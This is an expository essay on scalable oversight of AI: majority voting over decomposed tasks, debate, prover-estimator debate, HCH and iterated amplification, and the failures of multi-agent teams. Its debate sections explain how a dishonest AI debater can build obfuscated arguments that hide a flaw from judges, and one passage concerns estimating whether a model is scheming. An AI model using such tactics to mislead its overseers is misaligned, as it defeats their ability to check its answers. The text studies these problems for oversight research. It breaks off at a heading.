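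> chance that the right reply wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

When *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes picks the wrong move about once in a million moves, so the chance of finishing the million-move puzzle without a mistake would be about 34%. A lead of four raises that to 99%. Because one extra vote helps so much, the total number of votes needed grows only a little faster than the length of the task. In the experiment, the model's error rate on replies of normal length was closer to one in a thousand, and a lead of three was enough for the system to make all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

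The pieces had to be very small for this to work. At 99% accuracy per move, a model asked for 1,000 moves at once would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so two replies would hardly ever agree on the correct answer.

Meyerson and colleagues also had to deal with shared errors. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 random positions, it never got the same position wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, a few positions caused repeated mistakes. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted replies were a sign of confusion and that discarding them worked better than repairing them. Even so, one move needed 18 votes. In the sample wrong replies for that move, the model read one of the piles upside down, so it took the bottom disk, number 14, for the top one and put disk 13 on it. Nobody knows why that position was so much harder than the others.

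Few tasks are this easy to split. The researchers gave the model a complete strategy: if the last move wasn't of the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The only history a worker needs is the previous move. Each position has one correct reply, so a program can combine the answers by counting identical votes. The researchers already knew the correct moves, so they could measure the error rate in advance. They describe their experiment as a test of carrying out a plan, not of finding one.

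In a smaller experiment, models also chose how to split long multiplications and voted on the choice. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a step closer to HCH, but multiplication still has one right answer.

### Checking an argument one step at a time

Ought's last experiment with human participants tested a more ordinary kind of judgement. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

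The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on arguments of roughly one to five steps, and compared three versions of each argument.

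| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. The quotations therefore helped, but Ought couldn't show that adding subclaims helped further.

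The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. The figures in the bottom row therefore come from a much stricter rule, which the experimenters chose after seeing the data. A step failed if roughly the lowest estimate anyone gave for it was below 23%. With a more natural rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to reach 50%, accuracy was 59% and two-fifths of the accepted claims were false. Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments this short, because its results depended so heavily on the rule.

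Judges made some mistakes that quotations could not easily correct. They accepted a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200. In another argument, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a film banned in China was spreading and that the film had a political message. The conclusion was that the reviewer was glad the message was spreading, but the reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistry. Judges missed this gap in the reasoning, and no quotation from the review could have shown it to them.

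Requiring every step to pass also makes it hard to accept long arguments. The judges accepted 42% of true claims, which had about four steps on average. If every step had the same chance of passing, that chance was about 81%, and a true claim with 20 such steps would be accepted less than 2% of the time. Ought hoped deeper trees would instead be more accurate, because each step could be simpler, but it stopped the experiments before testing this.

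### Errors that nobody can find

In debate, a method from Irving and colleagues, two models argue in front of a judge, and nobody has to check every step. In a structured form of debate, one model defends an answer by dividing it into subclaims, and the other picks the subclaim it considers wrong. The first model then divides that subclaim, and they continue until they reach a claim small enough for a person to check. The debate follows a single path down a tree of questions, so in a tree of 1,093 questions on seven levels, it covers only seven.

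This works only if the critic can find the faulty branch. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. Judges had to pass a reasoning test but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument without already knowing the answer. The researchers found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

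There is a simple recipe for one. Suppose a debater wants to defend the false claim that a tunnel is safe. The debater picks a related statement that seems about as likely to be true as false, such as "the ground is stable", and argues for two subclaims:

- The ground is stable.
- If the ground is stable, the tunnel is safe.

Since the tunnel isn't safe, exactly one of the two subclaims is false. (In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.) A critic who knows nothing about the ground can't tell which. The debater then divides both subclaims in the same way, which gives four claims, one of them false. After six rounds there are 64 claims, each equally likely to be the false one, so someone who checks a single claim at random will find nothing wrong 98% of the time.

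The critic may have strong evidence that the tunnel is unsafe, such as the collapse of every similar tunnel, but that evidence doesn't help anyone find the faulty claim among the 64. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test proves that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to tell which.

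A judge can't safely reject every long argument whose weak point nobody can find, because honest arguments can look the same. In both cases, one debater says the whole argument deserves trust and the other says it probably contains a mistake. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the right side.

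One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to put into words. For example, someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to prove it to a beginner.

Another suggestion was to have both sides write out their complete arguments first. That works for arguments short enough to write down. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when the AI's own version of an argument is short, the version a human can judge may be far too long to write.

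Amplification has a problem similar to obfuscated arguments in debate, because a question may be split into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. The tree may then return a wrong answer that looks like one from a sound tree, and sometimes the only way to tell the two apart is to expand every branch. This argument is only a sketch, and even for debate, the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws.

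### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. One model, the prover, divides an answer into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the error. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The two models repeat this until a person judges the last claim. The prover gains points if the estimate was off in the stated direction and loses points if it was off in the other, in proportion to how far off it was.

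Suppose the prover offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator says that each has a 75% chance of being true. The prover picks one and says that 75% is too low. Three times in four the claim is true and the prover gains 0.25 points, but one time in four it is false and the prover loses 0.75. On average the prover gains

> ¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

If the prover is honest and can tell that all four subclaims are true, it gains 0.25 every time. A prover no longer gains from obfuscation, because if it has hidden the flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't beat the estimator's guesses.

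The proof needs two main assumptions. One is that an honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. The other is stability, which means that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't greatly change the conclusion. Specifically, if each answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

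Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose four out of six did. If one of those four is worthless and its result flips, the studies are tied and the claim fails. When exactly one of the four is bad and each is equally likely to be it, each study has only a ¼ chance of error, but the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4. An argument with 64 steps that must all be right is much more fragile. A 1/64 chance of error in each step can be enough to make it fail, so ρ is 64.

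A true but fragile argument can lose under these rules. The researchers accept this because a dishonest prover still can't expect to win with a fragile argument. However, Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge who trusted neither would already have been safe. The new rules let a judge trust long arguments that have plenty of independent support. For mathematics, where one wrong step matters, the researchers suggest computer-checked proofs instead.

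The result also holds only on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win a particular debate. The computation the estimator needs grows by a factor of about eight for each subclaim added per round. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. Three additional authors found an error in the main theorem's original definition of stability and fixed it in the July 2026 version. It is not yet known whether real models would learn to behave as the theorem predicts.

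### Ten papers and one assumption

Combining answers is easy when someone can state the rule for doing so. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer small factual questions about what an AI agent had done, then used a logic program to combine the answers. In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day of arrival. The flight and hotel are within budget at $450 and $300, but the flight lands on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on the 15th, so the program rejects the plan. The program combines the answers without error, but it can't correct a wrong answer. On average, this method beat asking a model for an overall verdict by 16.6%, although the verdicts treated as correct came from a vote of other models.

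No such rule exists for deciding whether a new AI system is safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticise, agents and researchers would have to combine a large body of research into one probability that the next model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to splitting this task among many workers.

Some subquestions would still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model can teach researchers about the real one. Experts could disagree about that, but the proposals assume that one person can answer each subquestion clearly and correctly. Splitting still helps if the subquestions are easier than the original question, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

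The other obstacle is that the answers are uncertain and their errors are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten assume that the persona selection model, a theory of how models behave, is correct. They give no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the problem.

Suppose the people assessing the model start at even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, together they change the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance, after everyone has read the papers, that the shared theory is wrong and all ten results are worthless. In that case the probability is still 50%. Overall it is

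> 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%.

That is about 50 times the first estimate, even though no paper's own analysis contains a mistake. Ten more papers that rely on the same theory would leave the figure at about 5%, but a single study that reduced the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would lower it to 0.6%.

This example is simple because everyone knows what the papers share. Real research has many such links. AI agents may share training data and a reward model, and human reviewers may share biases. Links can also involve several papers at once without showing up between any two of them. For instance, suppose someone tosses two coins and records each result and whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. Ten papers form 45 pairs, but 1,013 groups of two or more. A change in the model can also break many results at once. If the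 model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable.

A tree of workers makes these links harder to see. The worker at the top may read ten short answers from ten branches, while the theory they all depend on appears only several levels down. The workers who relied on it don't know about each other. The top worker can ask the workers in each branch what they assumed, but then has to read and compare much of the material that splitting the task was supposed to save it from reading. If the workers are copies of one person or model, they may all find the theory so obvious that none of them mentions it.

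Some methods try to represent these connections. Barnes and Christiano had debaters give each probability on the assumption that their earlier answers were right. A debater who knows that exactly one of two claims is false can then give the first a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers, so ten yes-or-no claims would require 1,024 probabilities. In both cases, someone still has to recognise the connection before they can account for it in the probabilities.

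Bowkis and colleagues point to forecasting and engineering safety, where analysts draw networks that show which pieces of evidence depend on each other. They also propose having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings. To test the new studies, another agent would read only those and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones. People would then have fewer results to check and combine, but if the old papers shared a mistaken assumption, the new studies could repeat it even if the agent predicted every conclusion correctly.

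## Does the failure of large organisations carry over?

The person at the top of a tree of workers is in much the same position as the head of a ministry. Both read short summaries of work they have no time to do themselves, and both can miss something important because the one person who knows it, several levels down, doesn't realise it matters. Wentworth's central argument against HCH is that governments and companies handle this problem badly, and that the tree would too.

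He made the argument in 2022, in the same post in which he discussed Ought's relay. It has four steps:

1. HCH is a bureaucracy of unlimited size. The person at the top has little time and hands parts of the problem to subordinates, who do the same.
2. Real bureaucracies work badly, although most of the people in them are decent and honestly trying to help.
3. Bad intentions therefore can't be the whole explanation. Coordination is scarce, and people who know different things struggle to understand each other.
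4. The workers in the tree imitate people, so they would have the same trouble.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which Wentworth had set out in two earlier essays. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* gives examples of coordination failures in which nobody was being selfish. A car dealership's salespeople sit apart from its marketing staff and don't know which cars the marketers are advertising. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the marines held one side of the island and the army the other, and their radios were incompatible. An army officer who needed the marines had to walk to a pay phone and get a connection through Fort Bragg, in the United States.

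HCH has the same communication layout as Grenada by design. Workers in different branches can't talk to each other, so a message has to go up to someone above both of them and back down. In a tree with four levels below the top, a message from the bottom of one main branch to the bottom of another goes through seven people. If each of them passes it on 90% of the time, it arrives 48% of the time. But the layout needs far fewer links, with only 120 in a tree of 121 workers, compared with 7,260 if every worker had to keep in touch with every other.

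Wentworth infers that coordination is scarce from how much people pay for it. Managers, entrepreneurs, investment bankers and property developers all coordinate other people and tend to earn well, especially when they coordinate many. But high pay can have other causes. One reader of the essay pointed out that such work is risky and depends on trust, contacts and credentials, which are also scarce.

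The other essay, *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, is about translating between people who see the same thing differently. Wentworth overheard a designer and an engineer argue for about half an hour over the designer's request to put one item at the top of a web page and leave everything else where it was. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, so adding an item at the top moved nothing else. In the engineer's software, which built pages from the top down, the new item pushed everything below it down. They wanted the same page, but neither knew which fact about their own tools the other was missing. They could at least tell that something was wrong. In a tree where each question gets a single reply, the engineer would have sent back a page with everything moved, and the designer might never have learned why.

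Defenders of HCH suggested that its information flows up to the person in charge, whereas in a real bureaucracy orders flow down. Wentworth answered that real subordinates make many decisions themselves and report a great deal upwards. Government intelligence agencies exist largely to inform the person at the top, and he knew of no evidence that they were less dysfunctional than other bureaucracies.

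### The lawyer and the business owner

Wentworth used the same reasoning to predict the outcome of "sandwiching" experiments, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. In these experiments, people without expertise try to get good work out of a model with more knowledge of the subject than they have. Experts, who take no part in the work, then judge the result. The name refers to the model's level of knowledge, which is between those of the two groups.

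Wentworth saw this as another attempt to split a problem, with the person supplying the purpose and the model supplying the expertise. He thought the results were predictable from his example of a business owner and a lawyer, who he expected would write a worse contract together than an owner trained in law would write alone. He had seen the same thing at work, where a product designer who could also code did far better than a designer and an engineer together. Even a well-meaning mortgage salesman, he thought, probably wouldn't find a customer as good a mortgage as the customer could find with the salesman's knowledge. He argued that people have had strong financial reasons to solve such problems for centuries and have found no general solution.

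One commenter objected that this misdescribes sandwiching, which can test any method of getting good results with limited help when someone else has the right answers. The method doesn't have to involve splitting anything. The lawyer could spend a month teaching the owner contract law, or the owner could hire a second lawyer to attack the first one's draft. An ordinary meeting between the owner and the lawyer tests only one of many methods.

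The analogy also sets a very high standard. Few owners are trained lawyers, and most hire one because they would otherwise have to write the contract themselves. Hiring a lawyer works well compared with that. Whether a similar arrangement works well enough for overseeing an AI depends on whether the AI would exploit whatever its overseer still didn't understand, as a lawyer who wanted to cheat the owner could.

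The nearest evidence comes from the 2026 studies of paid online raters, where choosing between the raters' answers and the model's brought almost no improvement. Wentworth would have predicted roughly this result, but the raters had little chance to question the model at length, let alone learn the subject from it.

### Why a team of copies might do better

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues rely on the comparison with human teams. Human organisations often do much better than individuals, which supports their assumption that several copies of a model can do better than one. They also give three reasons why copies should be easier to organise: the group need not be efficient, its members need not work at the same time, and there are no incentives or office politics to manage.

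Amplification can tolerate more inefficiency than a company can, because the group only has to do better than a single copy. One commenter on Wentworth's post guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people create ten times as much value as one. An employer paying 100 salaries would be unhappy with that, but it would be more than enough for amplification.

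Another commenter argued that companies show this happening. Among start-ups from the investment programme Y Combinator, the price at sale or flotation rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and nearly all those worth more than $100 million have over 100 staff. Wentworth replied that success leads to hiring, and that Instagram had, as he recalled, 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that 100 people can always match one person by letting one of them do the whole job. HCH depends on whether they can match that person when each does only a small piece. Company figures are weak evidence on this, because employees stay for months or years and learn the business.

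Some tasks can't be done in parallel, so having workers take turns removes one obstacle. But this isn't enough by itself, because the players in Ought's relay also took turns and didn't solve most of their problems.

Office politics caused more disagreement. Shah thought typical staff in typical bureaucracies didn't seem to share the organisation's goals at all. Wentworth asked why imitations of them would be any different. Shah replied that he was imagining a model that does the task about as well as a person but has none of a person's other wants. He called producing such a model the "hard part", and added that identical copies would have less politics even if they did have those wants. But people hoped HCH would be safe because its workers would think and judge as humans do, and that reason weakens as the workers become less like humans.

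Shah's next reason was that developers only have to design a way of working once. Spending a day teaching 10,000 employees a new procedure takes 10,000 days of their time, while one model can learn it once and every copy will know it. He thought the relay players could have done significantly better if they had agreed on a method in advance. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if this was why HCH would work better than a ministry, it should be central to the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He said some of Ought's work came close to such tests, and he knew of nobody else doing them.

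Shah also argued that size could be an advantage. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰, which could use strategies no human organisation has tried. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that while this might reverse at some enormous size, one could defend almost any idea by saying so. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if a large group does at least slightly better than a medium one, and a medium one better than a small one, which is the condition Christiano and colleagues had started from.

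Finally, Shah noted that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and that nobody would impose such rules on a tree of models. Another commenter wondered whether requiring every worker's reasoning to be transparent might be such a rule. Shah expected developers to be more careful about such feedback than outsiders are about the rules they impose on agencies.

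Another reply, which neither of them made much of, is that iterated amplification never assembles the enormous bureaucracy. The 2018 procedure splits each question only once per round, so the group at work is one person and a few copies of the current model. Wentworth is fairly optimistic about groups of that size. He thought a large number of copies of himself would do fine, mainly because they wouldn't end up using very many, and that a small team of them would do "way better" than he does alone. He expected the copies to politely refuse to take part in HCH and, if left to themselves, to form small teams, post on forums and offer rewards for solving problems. His argument therefore counts more against HCH as an ideal than against any single round of training, although the copies in a round can't talk to each other as his team would.

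Shah imagined that copies of himself would work very well together once they had practised a method. Wentworth suspected that most people believe this about themselves and that most of them are wrong.

### Conflicting interests or missing information

Wei Dai thought Wentworth had generalised too quickly from real organisations to HCH. Real people have different interests and values, even when they are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so organisations have to economise on them. A shortage of coordinators is a problem for a firm, but an HCH tree could include any number of them.

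Wentworth doubted that extra coordinators would achieve much, because if they were so valuable, firms would already spend a large part of their budgets on them, and most don't. He also gave a reason to distrust this argument: managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence. The argument also fits poorly with his essay, where he used coordinators' high pay as evidence that firms wanted more coordination than they had.

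Their main disagreement was about interests. Wei Dai had studied the theory of the firm, the part of economics that tries to explain why companies exist and take the form they do. Its models assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in the models would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why anyone forms a large hierarchical company instead of hiring independent contractors.

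Wentworth drew a different lesson from some of the same research. He thought a major obstacle was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution made a result better or worse. Economists usually treat this as a problem of incentives, because employees try to claim credit and avoid blame, but Wentworth thought it would be hard even if nobody did. Suppose a city builds a transit system on a tree's advice and the tunnels cost twice the estimate. Perhaps one worker chose unsuitable projects for comparison, another adjusted the figures wrongly, or the worker above them combined two sound answers badly. Even if they are all willing to admit the mistake, none of them can tell who made it, because each saw only a small part of the work.

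A commenter gave an example from the pandemic, in which the members of a shared house were spending hours every week negotiating what each of them could safely do. They replaced the rules with a tax of $1 per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID. The housemates already trusted each other to report their risks honestly, but the tax still removed most of the arguing because it gave each person information they had lacked and a simple way to weigh their own plans against the risk to the others.

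Wei Dai agreed that prices carry information, but added that people with conflicting interests also distort them. He still asked why a shared goal and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough. Another commenter suggested that a tree could devote 90% or even 99% of its work to designing incentives, monitoring workers and training them to reason well, which no company could afford. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to do all of that itself, which looked to him about as hard as the alignment problem.

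Wentworth described start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked, which had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everyone shared the same aim and few fought over credit. This supports his claim that such problems persist when interests agree, but the evidence is thin because it is one person's memory of a few small firms. He added that people tend by reflex to play down evidence against their own answers, and that their imitators would too.

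Economists give both Wei Dai and Wentworth some support. In *Why organizations fail*, Garicano and Rayo (2015) divide failures into cases where people don't want to act together and cases where they don't know how. Four of the five main parts of their survey deal with incentives, as Wei Dai would expect. But they explain the remaining cases much as Wentworth does. People have limited time and mental capacity, so even willing colleagues can't solve every problem or make themselves precisely understood. The survey also repeats Kenneth Arrow's argument that organisations exist partly because no individual can take in enough information. That gives companies a purpose even if everyone in them wants the same thing, contrary to Wei Dai's reading of the theory.

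The two accounts can be hard to tell apart even in a single case. Wentworth's essay attributes the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 to poor communication. Different agencies each knew part of the plot, and nobody checked an important fax in time. Garicano and Rayo attribute the failure to how the FBI divided authority and effort. Its field agents concentrated on solving their assigned cases and had less reason to work with others on the broad patterns that might have revealed a terrorist attack. Garicano and Rayo call their cases parables and don't offer them as proof of causation, so the share of their survey that deals with incentives doesn't show how often incentives are to blame.

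An even darker account of large organisations would support Wei Dai's position. A passage discussed in *So how on Earth (as opposed to Wentworld) are large organizations stable?* describes them as "runaway human monuments of dominance and submission", limited mainly by their budgets. If managers collect subordinates for status, copies trained only to answer questions would avoid much of the dysfunction.

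The two views lead to different predictions for identical, well-meaning copies. If large organisations fail mainly because of conflicting interests, a team of copies should work far better than a human team of the same size, and adding copies should help on most kinds of task. If the main cause is missing information, the copies will do well where a task already splits neatly and badly elsewhere, however much they agree. Being identical would remove some misunderstandings, such as the one between the designer and the engineer, since two copies start with the same ideas about how a page works. Others would remain, because the copies soon read different things. Shah, predicting the relay's result, remarked that explaining a solution is hard "even between two copies of me" when only one of them knows the answer.

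### What teams of model agents have shown

In 2022 nobody could watch such a team at work. Since then, developers have built many from language-model agents, which are models that can take actions such as running a search or editing a file. The agents often run on the same model and have no careers to advance, so these teams come closer than any company to testing which problems of large organisations remain without office politics.

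Much of the failure does carry over to teams of AI agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of such teams into 14 types, based on a close study of 150 records of their work. The full collection later grew to 1,642 records from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The failures fall into three groups: poor design of the system, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of the result. Some agents ignored what another agent had told them, failed to ask for clarification or repeated steps. Cemri and colleagues also note that the teams' gains over simpler set-ups on popular tests are often minimal.

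These faults are familiar from offices, and they appeared among agents with no reason to undermine each other, which favours Wentworth's view. Shah could still be partly right about the design failures, because a developer who improves the instructions improves them for every copy at once. But Cemri and colleagues concluded that the failures need more complex solutions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that accidents can come from interactions between parts that all work as intended, so checking each agent separately isn't enough.

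Some agents seem to give in to social pressure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents estimating probabilities. In one group, the agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, they worked in a chain, and the later ones produced a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence. People in meetings behave this way because of wants that Shah's ideal worker would not have, but these agents behaved as if they had them. A few case studies can't show how common this behaviour is.

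The largest controlled comparison is more favourable to teams, at least on some tasks. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and the same total computing budget. One model became unavailable for two of the tasks, which left 260 combinations. In the simplest teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In centralised teams, one agent gave out the work and combined the results, much as a worker does in HCH. The table shows the relative change in success rate for these two kinds of team, compared with a single agent.

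| Task | One agent alone | Separate agents | One agent in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing reported software problems | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

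In the financial tasks, one agent could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effects on its operations. When a fourth agent combined their findings, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, a single agent that needed a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and made the wall. The team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the available materials and a third craft the wall, but only the third had useful work to do. Across all the tasks and all four kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

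This pattern fits the information view better. The agents wanted the same thing in every task, yet the same arrangement nearly doubled success in one task and halved it in another, depending on how well the work could be divided. Wentworth would also expect this, since he never denied that some problems split well. Wei Dai's question remains open, however, because he asked about unlimited free labour, and these teams had to share one agent's budget, so every message they exchanged left less for thinking.

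The fixed budget also matters for Christiano's claim, because amplification only needs several copies to do better than one copy with one copy's budget, which is a much easier standard. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that its agents used 15 times more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That might be too expensive for a business, but it could be acceptable for amplification if the answers were better. The worker at the top of an HCH tree is also free not to split a question. A sensible one would make the diorite wall itself, and so avoid the worst losses in the table, as long as it could tell in advance which tasks to keep whole. Kim and colleagues' statistical model could often predict this, picking the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations they had held back, although it explained only about 37% of the variation in success itself.

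Having an agent in charge also limited the damage from mistakes, which supports having someone read and weigh the answers. By a measure that estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, separate agents multiplied errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. But teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

One finding was that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a task. This is awkward for iterated amplification because each round depends on the group outperforming the model it consists of, so the gains could run out as the model improves. A developer could then move on to harder questions, on which the model still does badly. But those questions would also have to divide into parts as neatly as financial analysis does, and their difficulty doesn't make that more likely.

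Kim and colleagues' teams had at most four agents, while developers now run far larger ones. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Frederick Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The paper reports that earlier studies attributed the limits of larger agent teams to repeated work, growing coordination effort and too little variety among the agents. Shah valued identical copies because they don't come into conflict, but they also tend to have the same ideas. The study compared software-development teams across a broad range of sizes, because little earlier work had measured team size, coordination and performance together. No real team is close to Shah's 2¹⁰⁰ workers, however, so such a comparison can test only the condition he accepted, that a larger group does at least slightly better than a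 smaller one.

Most of these experiments also hide less from each worker than HCH does. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each hold private information. They don't repeat steps or lose conversation histories, as teams with a shared workspace do. Other failures become worse, including not asking for clarification and distorting the task's intended scope. Agents also delegate work and then fail to use the results. One would expect these faults in a tree, but the agents in that study can serve different people, so conflicting interests may explain some of them.

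### When one worker can last all day

The 2022 debate assumed that each worker would have only a few minutes. By late 2026, a single agent often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so workers in a tree no longer have to stop just as they begin to understand the problem. A project of 1,000 working hours can be split into 4,000 pieces of 15 minutes or 125 pieces of eight hours. With fewer pieces, there are fewer handoffs where information can get lost. Each worker also has more time to understand the task, so one asked to price a tunnel can first find out why the tunnel is there.

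Longer-lived workers therefore weaken both Wentworth's objection and the case for having a tree. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that the benefits of teams shrink as models improve, and that one leading model often outperforms a group. And the tasks in HCH were short so that people could easily demonstrate and check them. An agent that keeps track of a whole project avoids the misunderstandings of a bureaucracy, but it does most of its reasoning in one long stretch that isn't divided into pieces small enough to check.

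## Training a model to stand in for the group

A tree of 1,093 workers needs about 273 hours of work to answer one question. A developer who wanted ten million answers to train a model on would have to pay for 2.7 billion hours. Copies of a model are much cheaper than people, but each answer would still cost about 1,093 times as much as asking one copy. So nobody would run the full tree, and iterated amplification splits each question only once.

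### The 2018 algorithm

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model in training X. To answer a question, H writes a subquestion, reads X's answer, writes another, and gives a final answer after a fixed number of subquestions. X then learns to produce that final answer directly from the original question.

X needs a very large number of examples, far more than H could produce. A second model, called H′, therefore learns to imitate H. It should need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers. Four processes run at the same time:

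1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what H does.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to reproduce those answers.

At first X answers at random, so it is no help to H. But H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. H has to stay involved throughout, because X's answers keep changing and H′ must learn how H would respond to the new ones.

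If this works, X approximates the answers of an enormous team of copies of H, with HCH as the ideal limit. X is trained only on questions and final answers, so it doesn't have to follow the team's steps. It may learn to solve all at once a problem that H could solve only in pieces. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. Learning this way also means that the finished model has no tree of small steps to inspect.

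The procedure resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves to improve on its neural network's initial judgement, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. The rules of Go determine who won, but amplification has no such outside check on its answers. Its only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the results.

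### Sixty-three steps from two questions

One of the 2018 test tasks shows how the model gets ahead of its teacher. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. The task is to find σᵏ(x), the item reached by starting at x and applying the rule k times. H can look up one step at a time and uses two formulas to halve the problem:

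> σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
>
> σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8 and 8 back to 1, and the question is where 1 ends up after 13 steps. Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H first asks X where 1 goes after six steps, and X returns 4. H then asks where 4 goes after six steps, and X returns 7. Finally, H looks up the next step from 7 and answers 2.

This works only if X can already answer six-step questions. X first learns the answers for two and three steps, which H can find without X. H then uses X's answers to work out four to seven steps, X learns those, and the process repeats for 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and finally 32 to 63 steps. Splitting a 63-step question all the way down would still take 63 look-ups, but once X can answer 31-step questions, H needs only two questions to X and one look-up.

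Mistakes still add up, because H's answer for 63 steps depends on both of X's answers being right. In the experiments, X was always slightly less accurate than the combination it was learning from. X improved because its answers to shorter questions kept getting better during training.

### Five toy tasks

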